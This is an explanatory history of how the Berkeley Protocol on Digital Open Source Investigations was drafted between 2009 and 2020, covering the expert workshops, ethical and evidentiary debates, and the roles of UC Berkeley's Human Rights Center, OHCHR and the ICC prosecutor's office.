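# How the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations Was Drafted

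## What the Protocol is and why it was wanted, 2009 to 2016

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a guide to finding, preserving and verifying public online material so that it can serve as evidence of human rights violations and international crimes. The Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley School of Law and the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) published it jointly on 1 December 2020. They wrote it for investigators, lawyers, archivists and analysts at courts, UN inquiries and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and for the judges who must weigh the resulting evidence.

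After an introduction, the Protocol has chapters on professional, methodological and ethical principles, the legal framework, and security. The remaining chapters follow the order of the work, from preparation through the investigation process (first search to final analysis) to reporting. The Protocol ends with a glossary and five annexes, mostly blank templates. It contains no instructions for particular software because the tools change too quickly.

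Open source information is anything a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorized access. The term is unrelated to open source software. Social media posts, satellite images and published government data all qualify. Information on a site that requires a login still counts if anyone may register. A user's answer to an investigator's question does not count, because information obtained through contact with individual users is "closed source". The drafters treated hacked and leaked files as technically open once public, but warned that law or ethics may restrict their use.

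Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what each holder did to it. Ashouri, Bowers and Warden (2014), citing a standard law dictionary in *The 2013 Salzburg Workshop on Cyber Investigations*, write that a party must show that possession was continuous and that the object stayed in substantially the same condition in each person's hands.

### What a court must know about a phone video

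An investigator in The Hague may find a phone video of an air strike on a hospital that an anonymous account posted the previous year, two days after the strike. *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights* (2019), by Mehandru and Alexa Koenig, describes how to check such material. Koenig was then executive director of the Human Rights Center.

The investigator tries to identify who filmed the clip, who may not be the uploader, and reads the filmer's other posts for signs that they were in the area. She compares buildings in the frame with satellite images to establish where it was filmed (geolocation), and uses shadows and weather records to help establish when (chronolocation). News articles and NGO reports may show whether anyone else recorded a strike there that day. Metadata, the details of time, place and device that software automatically attaches to a file, would shorten the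 work, but several platforms remove it, and companies that keep a copy are reluctant to release it without a formal legal request.

This effort is a response to known deceptions. Old footage often recirculates with a new date or place, and an editor can swap one army's insignia for another's. Staging is harder to detect because a staged video may be unaltered. Ashouri and colleagues cite footage from a Sri Lankan soldier's phone in 2009 that appeared to show the killing of prisoners. The Sri Lankan government argued that the killings were staged. Proof that nobody had altered the file would not have answered that objection. A UN special rapporteur brought in a forensic pathologist, a video analyst and a firearms expert to examine the footage.

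Chain of custody is another problem. The investigator can archive the hospital clip and compute its hash, a value calculated from the file's contents. If the same calculation gives the same value at trial, the file has not changed since she captured it. The hash cannot show what happened to the clip in the two days before the upload or in the year between upload and capture. Mehandru and Koenig acknowledge that investigators rarely start the chain of custody.

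How much such a gap matters depends on the court. Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Eric Stover, the Human Rights Center's faculty director, wrote in the Protocol's foreword that lawyers must typically establish authenticity and chain of custody for open source information to be admissible. The international case law that Ashouri and colleagues collected is less strict. These courts admit most evidence and decide later how much weight it deserves, and ICC judges held in *Lubanga* that no rule barred evidence because custody information was missing. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted aerial photographs from the United States although the prosecution had agreed not to discuss how they were obtained. But the Rwanda tribunal refused an incriminating audio tape until the journalist who had recorded it testified, even though four witnesses claimed to recognise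 the voice of the accused. In *Bemba*, ICC judges gave "little, if any" weight to a set of defence materials that included a weblog. An NGO worker saving videos in 2013 could not have worked out from these decisions what a court would require.

### Why investigators needed online material

International investigators tend to arrive late. A UN commission of inquiry, a temporary body that establishes facts about alleged violations but tries nobody, cannot start work until someone with the authority to create it does so. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its Office of the Prosecutor can open an investigation only after a referral from a member state or the UN Security Council, or with the judges' permission. The state concerned may then refuse entry. Even with access, investigators may have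 to avoid a site or a witness to protect people from reprisals, and most lack police powers in the territory. Online material, however, can be collected from a distance and while events are still going on.

The ICC had another reason to look beyond the people it could interview: its witnesses were vulnerable to bribes and threats. *Witness Interference in Cases before the International Criminal Court* (2016), a survey of over 200 public court documents by the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal organisation, found allegations of witness interference in eight of the nine cases on war crimes or crimes against humanity that had reached the trial stage by July 2016. The researchers had no power to verify the allegations. The ninth case was that of Al-Mahdi, who pleaded guilty to destroying cultural property in Mali. Mehandru and Koenig wrongly attribute the figure to the Office of the Prosecutor's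 strategic plan for 2016 to 2018. The prosecutor's own wording was vaguer, saying that "almost all cases" at the confirmation and trial phases had met with obstruction of justice, particularly witness tampering.

The survey gives numbers of witnesses for four cases, and they rest on very different footings.

| Case | Witnesses concerned | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| *Lubanga* | 9 of 36 prosecution witnesses | Judges found them not credible, and thought it likely that three prosecution intermediaries had coached witnesses to lie |
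| *Bemba* | 14 of 34 defence witnesses | Conviction, with proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| *Ruto and Sang* | At least 8 prosecution witnesses | Arrest warrants for three people, on "reasonable grounds to believe" |
| *Muthaura and Kenyatta* | 7 prosecution witnesses | The prosecution withdrew them because of fear, unwillingness to testify, false testimony or recantation |

Mehandru and Koenig use the first two rows. They describe the *Bemba* offence as coercion, while the Open Society Justice Initiative describes the finding as a plan to influence witnesses corruptly. The Justice Initiative (2017) lists the five accused as Jean-Pierre Bemba, his lawyer Aimé Kilolo, the defence team member Jean-Jacques Mangenda, the Congolese parliamentarian Fidèle Babala, and Narcisse Arido. Their sentences in March 2017 were the court's first for witness tampering.

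Honest witnesses also make mistakes. Mehandru and Koenig quote the forensic psychologist John Yuille, who told the ICC in 2016 that people rebuild a memory each time they recall it rather than replaying it like a tape. They also cite the acquittal of Laurent Gbagbo and Charles Blé Goudé in January 2019 for lack of evidence, and suggest that online material might prevent such outcomes. That suggestion is a guess, since they do not identify any online item that would have changed the result. The witness figures make a good case for some kind of corroboration, but a weaker one for online video in particular, because people who would coach a witness might also stage a video.

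By the mid-2010s investigators had plenty of this material but no agreed way of handling it. Bachelet and Stover called its use up to then "largely ad hoc". Journalists and activists had developed most of the methods for their own purposes, and material good enough to publish may not satisfy a criminal court. Mehandru and Koenig observe that activists often overlooked chain of custody. The quantities were also enormous. The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves footage of the Syrian war, held more than 1.4 million videos, according to a figure their article took from the group's website in 2019. A written standard could address some of these difficulties, but not poor internet connections or the removal of content by platforms, which Peake lists among the obstacles in *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions*.

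### From Berkeley to Salzburg, 2009 to 2014

Bachelet and Stover trace the Protocol back to a conference held on the Berkeley campus in May 2009, "The Soul of the New Machine". The MacArthur Foundation's notice, *International Conference on "The Soul of the New Machine"* (2009), lists its two themes as advocacy and the gathering and documenting of evidence, and its dates as 3 to 5 May. The Tor Project's *Andrew at Soul of a New Machine Conference* (2009) gives the dates as 4 and 5 May and mentions a competition for uses of mobile phones in human rights work. The conference included speeches, workshops and demonstrations by software developers. Rising Voices' *A New Era of Human Rights Advocacy* (2009) also describes a parallel event in New York, where a speaker explained how bloggers in Madagascar had reported abuses during that year's coup, and mentions groups that followed remotely from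 Colombia and Egypt.

Much of this concerned publicising abuses more than proving them. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that the artist and geographer Trevor Paglen opened the conference by doubting whether exposing abuses could still shame governments into changing policy. Neither announcement proposed a common standard for evidence. Two years later, a message on the Ssc-dev mailing list, *Advancing the New Machine*, from the organisers of a follow-up conference, said the 2009 meeting had established "the lay of the land", which seems fair. The foreword's signatories drew the connection between 2009 and the Protocol afterwards.

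The first Salzburg Workshop on Improving War Crimes Investigations, held in Austria from 23 to 25 October 2013, had a much clearer connection with courts. The Human Rights Center sponsored it with the Office of the Prosecutor, the Salzburg Global Seminar and CITRIS, a University of California technology institute. Prosecutors, cyber investigation specialists, human rights investigators and funders discussed how to improve the gathering and analysis of digital evidence, according to CITRIS's notice of *Digital Fingerprints* (2014). Ashouri and colleagues had prepared their survey of case law as a background paper, supervised by Stover and three other professors. The survey ended with open questions, including how to preserve a video uploaded without any information about its owner.

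*Digital Fingerprints*, the workshop's report, recommended that the ICC's member states pay for the court to build its own cyber-investigation capacity, according to Koenig's summary in HuffPost in early 2014. It also recommended that the court form closer partnerships with human rights groups on the ground, who were often present when crimes occurred. The court had hired a cyber investigator only the year before. On the report's recommendation, court staff attended RightsCon, a technology and human rights conference in San Francisco, where they compared their equipment to an outdated flip phone in a world of smartphones. Koenig did not list a general standard for online investigation among the report's recommendations.

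She came closer to one in describing the plan for the second Salzburg workshop, in September 2014. The workshop was to be a forum for establishing protocols by which NGOs could give the ICC information in a form that helped prosecutions. *First Responders* (Rayner, Koenig and colleagues, 2014) reports on the meeting, where participants discussed how NGOs, journalists, forensic scientists, health professionals and others who reach the scene early could best work with courts in collecting evidence. This included much more than online material, such as a doctor's notes on an injury. The concern with first responders carried over into the Protocol, whose intended readers include "digital first responders" such as community organisations and independent researchers.

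### The Investigations Lab

The Human Rights Center soon had first-hand experience of the problem. It started a Technology and Human Rights Program in 2015, according to its *Human Rights Investigations Lab*, and opened the lab of that name as a pilot in autumn 2016. Koenig and Lampros's *The Human Rights Investigations Lab* (2020) describes it as the first university-based effort of its kind. Undergraduate and graduate students learned to search for, collate and verify public online information for journalists, human rights organisations and courts. A PBS report shows students working on a video with training from Amnesty International. They take a screenshot to search for earlier copies of the image, look up the name of a pharmacy visible in the shot and ask whether anyone can translate. By the 2018–2019 academic year, the lab was training up to 100 students a year from more than 20 subjects,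 Gretchen Kell of UC Berkeley reported.

As the lab became known, organisations around the world began sending it questions. "We couldn't answer most of them," Koenig told Berkeley Law's news service, in an article that the blog flyingpenguin excerpted as *Social Media Protocol for Evidence of War Crimes*. One example she gave was how to collect and store user-generated content so that it would be useful in later legal proceedings. She said the center realised that others were struggling too.

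Koenig was speaking after the Protocol existed, and her account makes it sound as if the idea came from the messages the lab received. The question of preservation was already in the Salzburg background paper three years before the lab opened. The lab probably added urgency, because its students were now producing the kind of material whose legal value nobody could vouch for. The center took the question to a group of experts at Bellagio, Italy, in October 2017.

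### The Minnesota and Istanbul Protocols

Bachelet and Stover describe the Berkeley Protocol as following the example of two earlier UN manuals, each of which turned a technical discipline into guidance for human rights cases.

The Minnesota Protocol of 1991, which covers suspicious deaths, is the older of the two. According to The Advocates for Human Rights' *Advocates Archive*, groups sympathetic to the leaders under suspicion were investigating political killings in the early 1980s. The Advocates, then called the Minnesota Lawyers International Human Rights Committee, brought lawyers and forensic scientists together to write a neutral procedure modelled on a police homicide inquiry. The United Nations (1991) published the result as a manual, with model protocols for legal investigations, autopsies, and the exhumation and analysis of skeletal remains. In the foreword to the revised edition,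 OHCHR's *Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death* (2016), then High Commissioner Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein explained that the first drafters saw that investigators lacked a practical guide and outsiders lacked a norm by which to judge an investigation. The Berkeley drafters later set out to fill the same two gaps for online investigations. European and Inter-American human rights courts have used the Minnesota text, so a manual written by volunteers can acquire some legal force.

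The Minnesota Protocol had the advantage of building on a text that governments had negotiated. According to OHCHR's background note to the 2016 edition, it was written to supplement a set of UN principles on unlawful killings, which the General Assembly endorsed in 1989. The Berkeley Protocol had no such text to supplement, and states in its introduction that no universal guidelines or standards existed for online investigations. According to the same OHCHR note, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, began revising the Minnesota Protocol with OHCHR in 2014, with Stuart Casey-Maslen as research coordinator. Both men later joined the Berkeley Protocol's advisory committee.

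The Istanbul Protocol covers torture in the way the Minnesota Protocol covers killings. It guides doctors and lawyers in recognising and recording the physical and psychological effects of torture, so that their records can be used as evidence in court. OHCHR endorsed it in 1999 and revised it in 2004. More than 180 experts in 51 countries contributed to a further edition in 2022, according to Physicians for Human Rights (2022).

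Stover worked on both the Minnesota and Berkeley protocols. The 1991 Minnesota manual acknowledges him among its specialists, as former director of the Science and Human Rights Program at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which contributed to the work. The list of participants in the 2016 revision, available on Atlas of Torture, describes him as a co-author of the 1991 text, but neither document identifies the parts he wrote. He later served on the Berkeley Protocol's three-member coordinating committee with Koenig and the legal researcher Lindsay Freeman.

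## The three expert workshops, 2017 to 2019

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center list three meetings in the Protocol. The first was in Bellagio in October 2017, and the other two were in 2019, at the University of Essex and in The Hague. The participant lists have 69 entries but 61 different people, counting one unnamed UN official, because six people attended more than one meeting. Only Koenig and Freeman attended all three.

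| Meeting | Subject in the Protocol's list | Participants | From the Human Rights Center | From the ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellagio, October 2017 | Using open source information to investigate grave crimes | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| University of Essex, 2019 | Building an ethical framework | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| The Hague, 12 April 2019 | Legal issues | 30 | 3 | 4 |

### Bellagio: grave crimes and a common vocabulary

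Two months before the Bellagio meeting, the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of murdering 33 people, or ordering their murder, in seven incidents. *Open Source Evidence and the International Criminal Court* (Mehandru and Koenig, 2019) reports that the warrant relied heavily on social media, including a Facebook video in which Al-Werfalli shoots a hooded person several times. But a warrant requires only "reasonable grounds to believe". Emma Irving of Leiden University explained in *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* (2019) that a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the difficulty lay in authenticating a Facebook video to that standard.

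The Human Rights Center convened the workshop and later thanked the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center and other donors for financial support. Besides the four ICC staff, the participants included Alan Tieger of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, Hadi Al Khatib of the Syrian Archive, and Kelly Matheson of WITNESS, which teaches activists to film abuses in a way that courts can use. Stuart Casey-Maslen and Thomas Probert had both worked on the 2016 revision of the Minnesota Protocol, so the group had some experience writing such a text. Mehandru and Koenig's longer article on social media and human rights also mentions diplomats and a representative of the Geneva Academy, but the Protocol's list doesn't identify anyone as either.

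Koenig, Andrea Lampros and Stover wrote up the meeting as *The New Forensics* (2018), which ICC Forum's *Background Materials* date to 9 July of that year. *The New Forensics* recommends a protocol. Citing specific pages of it, Mehandru and Koenig report that the participants agreed on several outputs to advance the field, including an international protocol to improve the quality and consistency of collecting and verifying online evidence. The Human Rights Center began drafting as a result. In the same article, Mehandru and Koenig write that the experts gathered to discuss legal standards, "including a possible protocol", so the idea was already on the agenda.

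Mehandru and Koenig draw much of their case for standards from *The New Forensics*. Criminal investigators use open source information to find new facts and to check existing information, including witness accounts. They need to know how to handle it so that it keeps its value as evidence, and judges need to know how to assess its reliability and how much weight to give it. The workshop paper also stressed the need for a secure chain of custody and for legal systems equipped to authenticate data, according to *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes*.

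Bellagio's best-documented contribution to the finished text is the definition of open source information. Mehandru and Koenig report in their essay on the ICC that the group's version already listed observation, request and purchase, the Protocol's three ways of obtaining such information. The group defined open source intelligence as the part of this information that serves intelligence purposes. Mehandru and Koenig credit these definitions to the workshop and also cite the draft protocol for them, so the definitions had moved from the workshop into the draft by April 2019. The longer article, which bases its definition on the draft, excludes information obtained illegally or through legal process. In the published Protocol, this exclusion became the condition about legal status and unauthorized access.

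The participants also agreed on five principles that the protocol should at least include, which Mehandru and Koenig set out as follows:

- preservation, because platforms and users remove material;
- legality, meaning respect for human rights norms, privacy and the law;
- transparency of methods, so that another expert could explain the investigation to a court and ideally repeat it;
- security, which covers the physical, digital and psychological safety of the investigator, the person under investigation, whoever made or posted the item, and anyone who appears in it;
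- objectivity, which obliges legal investigators to look for exonerating as well as incriminating information.

Ethics was to run through all five. In the Protocol, security and the legal framework each have a chapter, and preservation has a section in the chapter on the investigation process. Transparency and objectivity have no heading in the table of contents, though they would fit naturally in the chapter on principles. The Human Rights Center began drafting on the basis of the Bellagio agreement, so the Protocol's coverage of these subjects probably comes partly from that agreement. This is harder to show than it is for the definition, because almost any manual on the subject would discuss security and the law.

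The group also proposed a community of practitioners who would review one another's investigations, possibly with a standing roster of experts. No chapter or annex of the Protocol is about a roster.

### Essex: consent, harm and credit

In 2019 the Human Rights Center ran a separate workshop on ethics with the University of Essex's Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project. Essex Human Rights Centre's *Autumn 2019 Newsletter* (2019) describes an expert workshop with Berkeley on the need for a human rights-based approach to open source data. This was almost certainly the same event, but the newsletter gives no date. The Protocol lists the Essex workshop before the April meeting in The Hague, which suggests that it took place early in the year.

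The ICC sent nobody. Four participants came from the university and others from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and The Engine Room, a non-profit that advises civil society groups on technology and data. The list also includes a representative of OHCHR's Methodology, Education and Training Section, who is unnamed because OHCHR does not attribute contributions to its employees. Neither of the other two lists includes anyone from OHCHR.

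The newsletter reports no conclusions. The nearest thing to a contemporary account is a talk Koenig gave in London on 20 June 2019, although she did not present it as a summary of the workshop. According to Sen (2019), in *Wanted*, Koenig admitted that an ethical framework for open source researchers was difficult to assemble, but saw growing consensus on three areas: the safety of everyone involved and of the data; accuracy, supported by peer review, open methods and proper training; and respect for other people, including attention to whose stories investigators tell and whom they make vulnerable.

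A fuller treatment of ethics came in a white paper that the University of Essex's *Open Source Investigations* had announced for late 2019. The paper, Dubberley and Ivens (2022), *Outlining a Human-Rights Based Approach to Digital Open Source Investigations*, appeared in March 2022 with a companion, The Engine Room's *The Responsible Open Source Investigations Workbook* (2022). Sam Dubberley and Gabriela Ivens had both attended the workshop. When Dubberley announced the two texts in *Report + Workbook*, he said the aim was to keep human rights organisations from damaging the rights they set out to protect.

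Consent is difficult because a person who posts a video makes it public without agreeing to its use in an investigation, and the people in it may not know it exists. Asking for permission can endanger the person who filmed it if a government is monitoring their messages. Guzman and Dyer's *10 questions we're asking about ethics & open source research* cites the then-unpublished Essex report's view that informed consent "is not always possible" and that investigators have to balance it against other risks. The Engine Room recommends making first contact through a private channel, moving quickly to a secure one, and explaining the purpose and the risks. If investigators don't have consent, it suggests linking to the original post instead of copying it, so that the uploader can still take it down.

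That advice is sensible for publishing but would be ruinous for keeping evidence, because posts disappear, which is why the Bellagio group had put preservation on its list. An investigator can archive the video privately and link to it publicly, but the archive may then hold something its maker has tried to withdraw. Guzman and Dyer describe a related conflict between mass archiving, which saves documentation from erasure, and the principle that investigators should collect only what they know they will use.

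Even accurate work can harm the people shown. A recent satellite image may reveal where civilians are hiding, and a correctly geolocated video may lead local security forces to the person who filmed it. The Engine Room suggests measures such as delaying publication, consulting people who know the area, and blurring the faces even of alleged perpetrators, who have a right to a fair trial. Sometimes the right decision is to do nothing. Guzman and Dyer recount that in 2016, civilians in besieged Aleppo asked Jonathan Drake, a remote sensing specialist, to plot a safe route out of the city from satellite images. His team refused because it could not verify a route or communicate the risks.

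Investigators can also be harmed by hacking, retaliation and the material itself. According to DFRLab's *360/OS 2019* (2019), Koenig told the London conference that large quantities of graphic content affect everyone who works with it, and that "it's not a question of strength". The workbook recommends a "resiliency plan" in which teams warn colleagues before sending distressing files, turn off the sound, take notes good enough that nobody has to watch a clip twice, and rotate people onto other work. In Responsible Data's *Responsible Open Source Investigations for Human Rights Research*, Ivens adds that such individual habits have limited effect without a commitment from the organisation.

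Credit is perhaps the least obvious of these issues. An investigation published in London or New York may depend on someone who filmed under fire and on volunteers who sorted the footage, and an imbalance of power within a team can decide who is named. Naming people may also put them at risk. The Engine Room proposes discussing credit before the work starts, offering to credit people under a pseudonym or an organisation's name, and keeping a procedure for adding or removing names after publication.

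The Protocol has a section on ethical principles, a chapter on security, and a section on "resilience plan and self-care". These correspond to most of the Essex agenda, but credit has no heading of its own. How much the workshop contributed can only be inferred. The Bellagio security principle, for example, already included concern for the investigator's psychological safety. The finished report and workbook cannot have shaped the Protocol, which was published more than a year before them, but Dubberley, Ivens and The Engine Room's Zara Rahman all reviewed the Protocol after attending the Essex workshop. The workbook takes its definition of open source information from the Protocol, in slightly different words.

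The workbook is also a different kind of document, in which readers mark on a line from "never" to "yes" whether they would use hacked data, or a false name to enter a closed Facebook group. In one sample answer, the investigator rejects the false name because they are preparing for court and will have to disclose how they found the information. In another, the investigator accepts it because a suspect who noticed the investigation might delete important material. A team can settle such a question according to its own values, but if it hopes to use the result in court, it also has to consider how a judge would view its decision.

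### The Hague: what a court would accept

The Human Rights Center organised the "Roundtable on Legal Issues Arising from Open Source Investigations", held on 12 April 2019 at Leiden University's premises in The Hague. Leiden's Grotius Centre and the War Crimes Committee of the International Bar Association sponsored it. SITU Research (2019), a firm that reconstructs events from footage filmed by citizens, announced that its partner Brad Samuels would take part and described the purpose as developing new international protocols for online investigations.

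This was the largest of the three meetings and the one with the most people from official investigations. They included the four from the ICC and three from the Kosovo Specialist Prosecutor's Office, one of whom was Tieger, who had changed jobs since Bellagio. Four more came from UN investigative bodies, two from the mechanism for Syria and one each from the bodies for Myanmar and for Islamic State crimes in Iraq. Practising lawyers and academics also attended, as did NGOs and investigative groups such as Bellingcat, the Commission for International Justice and Accountability, and eyeWitness to Atrocities. No one is listed as a judge, although the Protocol is also meant to help judges evaluate open source work.

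Neither SITU Research's notice nor the Protocol records what the participants concluded. The essay on the ICC that Mehandru and Koenig published three days later does, however, give a fair idea of the problems. ICC judges apply a three-part test to each item of evidence:

1. It must be relevant, making a disputed fact more or less probable.
2. It must have probative value, which depends on its reliability and on how far it is likely to influence the decision on a particular issue.
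3. It must not prejudice the rights of the accused.

For a video found online, reliability means being able to show where the investigator obtained it and, if it has since disappeared, when. Mehandru and Koenig also warn of prejudice, because a skilfully edited compilation can make guilt look certain when the underlying events do not support it. Defence lawyers and judges may also lack the expertise to question such new methods. Courts may exclude evidence obtained unfairly and illegally, for instance by deception, so they could exclude evidence obtained through the false Facebook profile debated in the Essex workbook. Mehandru and Koenig add that European data protection law might change how courts treat social media content, because it sets strict rules for accessing and storing it.

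The Hague round table plausibly helped to shape the Protocol's chapter on the legal framework. The chapter's sections on jurisdiction, investigative powers, rules of procedure and evidence, and privacy and data protection closely match the round table's subject, and the participants included people working under several different sets of rules. However, the Bellagio group had already named legality as a principle, and the Protocol's foreword and participant lists do not attribute any passage to the Hague meeting.

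### The draft in public and the missed date

The Human Rights Center's staff were discussing standards with outsiders well before the text was ready. On 13 November 2018 Koenig and Freeman led a three-hour session with Virgil Ivan-Cucu of EuroMed Justice on guidelines for the treatment of open source evidence, according to the programme of The Hague Academy of International Law's *Advanced Course on International Criminal Law* (2018). The programme does not mention the draft, but the session probably covered it. The audience was the course's enrolled participants. Four other speakers on the course, Irving, Carsten Stahn, Cristina Ribeiro and Michelle Jarvis, attended the round table with Koenig and Freeman five months later.

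The draft had a name by March 2019, when *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes*, an essay on the ICC, called it the "International Protocol on Open Source Investigations". The subtitle, also given there, described the text as a manual and limited its scope to international criminal and human rights investigations. The essay cites the Human Rights Center as the sole author, reports that the ICC's Office of the Prosecutor was taking part, and gives late 2019 as the publication date. In their longer article, Mehandru and Koenig were less definite about the date, giving 2019 in a footnote and "by 2020" in the main text. Neither article mentions OHCHR as a publisher.

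Liechtenstein, the Human Rights Center and the legal organisation Global Rights Compliance hosted a public discussion on standards for fact-finding with new technology on 3 December 2019, during the annual assembly of the ICC's member states. *ASP18 Side Event* (Van Eeten, 2019) introduces Freeman as head of drafting for the International Protocol. Stephen Rapp, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, praised Bellingcat's investigation into the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine as crucial in finding those responsible. But Freeman pointed out that Bellingcat had begun piecing the evidence together within hours and without guidance, which made the results difficult to use in court.

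Ashley Jordana of Global Rights Compliance made a similar complaint about Syrian footage, much of which she considered unusable because it was poorly preserved and its chain of custody was incomplete. Koenig argued that the professions involved needed shared terminology, a concern that goes back to the definitions drawn up at Bellagio. Asked about handing investigations to the public, Freeman warned that an online crowd can turn violent and that the violence can spread offline. She did not reject crowdsourcing, but said nobody had yet developed a proper way to do it. Van Eeten's summary records no comment from any government on the draft's wording, so the event seems to have focused more on the need for a protocol than on its contents.

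The text appeared about a year later than planned. In 2020, Guzman and Dyer still described it as upcoming. On 1 November that year, one month before the launch, the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict's *IPS Participates in International Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) still used the working title, adding "Digital" only in the headline. None of these notices explains the delay or the later change of name. By publication, the "manual" had become a "practical guide", the subtitle also mentioned humanitarian law, and "Berkeley" had replaced "International", in keeping with the Minnesota and Istanbul protocols, which are also named after places.

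## Writing and reviewing the text with the UN and the ICC prosecutor's office

The Human Rights Center wrote the text between the Bellagio workshop of October 2017 and the launch in December 2020. Lindsay Freeman, Alexa Koenig and Eric Stover, all from the center, formed the coordinating committee. The Protocol does not specify their individual roles, but later biographies describe Freeman's and Koenig's. Just Security's *Lindsay Freeman* says that she led the drafting, while Physicians for Human Rights' *Advisory Council* credits Koenig with directing the Protocol's development. People often write such biographies themselves, but the description of Freeman matches the one given at the public discussion in December 2019, before the text was finished.

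Another 44 people belonged to an editorial committee, an advisory committee or a group of "additional expert reviewers". Nobody belonged to more than one.

| Group | Members | Attended a workshop | From UC Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating committee | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Editorial committee | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Advisory committee | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Additional expert reviewers | 16 | 8 | 6 |

Many members of the editorial committee had run criminal cases. Richard Goldstone had been chief prosecutor of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, Brenda Hollis was a co-prosecutor at the Cambodian war crimes court, and Alex Whiting headed investigations at the Kosovo Specialist Prosecutor's Office. But it also included Liechtenstein's ambassador to the UN, Christian Wenaweser, and Susan Wolfinbarger, who had directed a project on geospatial technology. The advisory committee had more experience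 with UN inquiries. Paulo Sérgio Pinheiro and Hanny Megally sat on the commission of inquiry on Syria, and Françoise Hampson sat on the one for Burundi. Several advisers had worked on the Minnesota or Istanbul protocols.

The additional reviewers were closer to both the daily work of online investigation and the drafters. Four came from the Human Rights Center itself and two from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. One of the four, Félim McMahon, had attended the Bellagio workshop as an ICC employee. The Protocol does not describe any group's duties or record which comments the drafters accepted.

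### OHCHR

Bachelet and Stover say in the foreword that the center's work "aligned well" with OHCHR's efforts to write guidance for commissions of inquiry, fact-finding missions and its own staff, who were all using more online material. OHCHR's Methodology, Education and Training Section, which had sent a representative to the Essex workshop, contributed through specialised working groups.

A UN inquiry doesn't try anyone, but it needs evidence that would satisfy a criminal court because a video its analysts save for a report to diplomats may later be used in a trial. The Protocol uses Myanmar as an example. A UN fact-finding mission there used open source information alongside first-hand accounts. Partly because of the mission's findings, the Human Rights Council later set up an investigative mechanism for Myanmar and told the mission to hand over its information, including its open source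 work. The Gambia also relied on the mission's reports when it brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice.

The definitions show some effort to reconcile how courts and UN inquiries use the same terms. In international trials, judges assess the credibility of a witness and the reliability of the testimony. Under OHCHR's 2015 guidance for commissions of inquiry, interviewers assess both the credibility and the reliability of the person. The Berkeley Protocol quotes both usages, then defines credibility as trustworthiness, reliability as performing consistently or as expected, and veracity as agreement with the facts.

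OHCHR and the center also put the text through what the foreword calls "a rigorous process of review, revision and validation", in line with international standards for new methodology. Bachelet and Stover do not identify the standards, the number of rounds or the people who gave final approval. OHCHR has a policy of not naming its staff, and the Protocol thanks only "many colleagues" there, so it is unclear whether OHCHR rewrote whole chapters or mainly checked them. The citations from 2019 named the Human Rights Center as sole author, but the UN's catalogue record for the 2022 edition lists both institutions as authors.

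### The Office of the Prosecutor

The ICC prosecutor's office had been building up its digital work for several years and had created a Digital Forensics Team in 2013, according to Mehandru and Koenig's essay on the court. Michel de Smedt, the director of its investigations division, saw online evidence as a way to make up for the years that often pass between a crime and the arrival of ICC investigators. By April 2019 the office was helping to develop the Protocol. It was also gathering information on how other courts and war crimes units handled open source content and what guidance they lacked.

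De Smedt joined the editorial committee. Cristina Ribeiro, an investigations coordinator in the prosecutor's office, and Patricia Sellers, the prosecutor's special adviser on gender, joined the advisory committee. The Protocol gives a "special acknowledgement" to the office's Online Investigations Working Group but does not name its members. The foreword mentions the expertise of the office's specialised working groups, so this group probably advised the drafters or commented on drafts. No published account describes what the group changed.

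Freeman was connected to the office too. Her article *Hacked and Leaked* (Freeman, 2021) identifies her as a consultant to it but doesn't give her start date. The office's help gave the drafters access to people who handle this evidence professionally. But the office is also one side in every ICC trial and has an interest in its methods becoming the accepted ones.

### Judges, defence lawyers and the 150 consultations

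The committees and reviewers included nobody listed as a sitting judge, and neither did The Hague round table. Two members had been judges, Goldstone at South Africa's Constitutional Court and Navi Pillay at the ICC and the Rwanda tribunal. The drafters may have had a good reason for not including sitting judges, since a judge who helped write the standard might later have to rule on evidence collected under it.

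Nobody is labelled as defence counsel either, but affiliations can be misleading. The list for The Hague round table gives Melinda Taylor's affiliation only as the "International Criminal Court", but she is known for defending accused people there. Steven Powles, who attended the same meeting, came from a barristers' chambers, and barristers may act for either side. No association of defence lawyers appears, although defence lawyers would be the ones to challenge online evidence at trial. Most of the courts' contribution clearly came from prosecutors and investigators.

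Bachelet and Stover write in the foreword that the work involved "more than 150 consultations with experts" and input from stakeholders such as UN investigators. Blinken OSA's *The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations is Launched*, a notice from an archive of human rights collections, instead describes consultations "involving over 150 experts from across the world". More than 150 consultations could involve fewer than 150 experts, because one expert can be consulted several times. The committees, reviewers and workshop participants in the Protocol come to 88 different people, including the unnamed UN official at Essex, so a total of 150 would require more than 60 others. Some might have come from the prosecutor's working group and OHCHR's staff, and the center could have interviewed people it did not list. The foreword's wording is safer because it comes from the two institutions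 that did the work, though it does not define a consultation.

The Human Rights Center thanks the Sigrid Rausing Trust, the Oak Foundation, individual donors at UC Berkeley, Open Society Foundations and the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center for funding. The acknowledgement does not mention amounts or any spending by OHCHR. Aryeh Neier, president emeritus of Open Society Foundations, sat on the advisory committee, and Steve Kostas of the Open Society Justice Initiative attended the Bellagio workshop. No one is listed as representing the other funders.

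### Principles instead of tools

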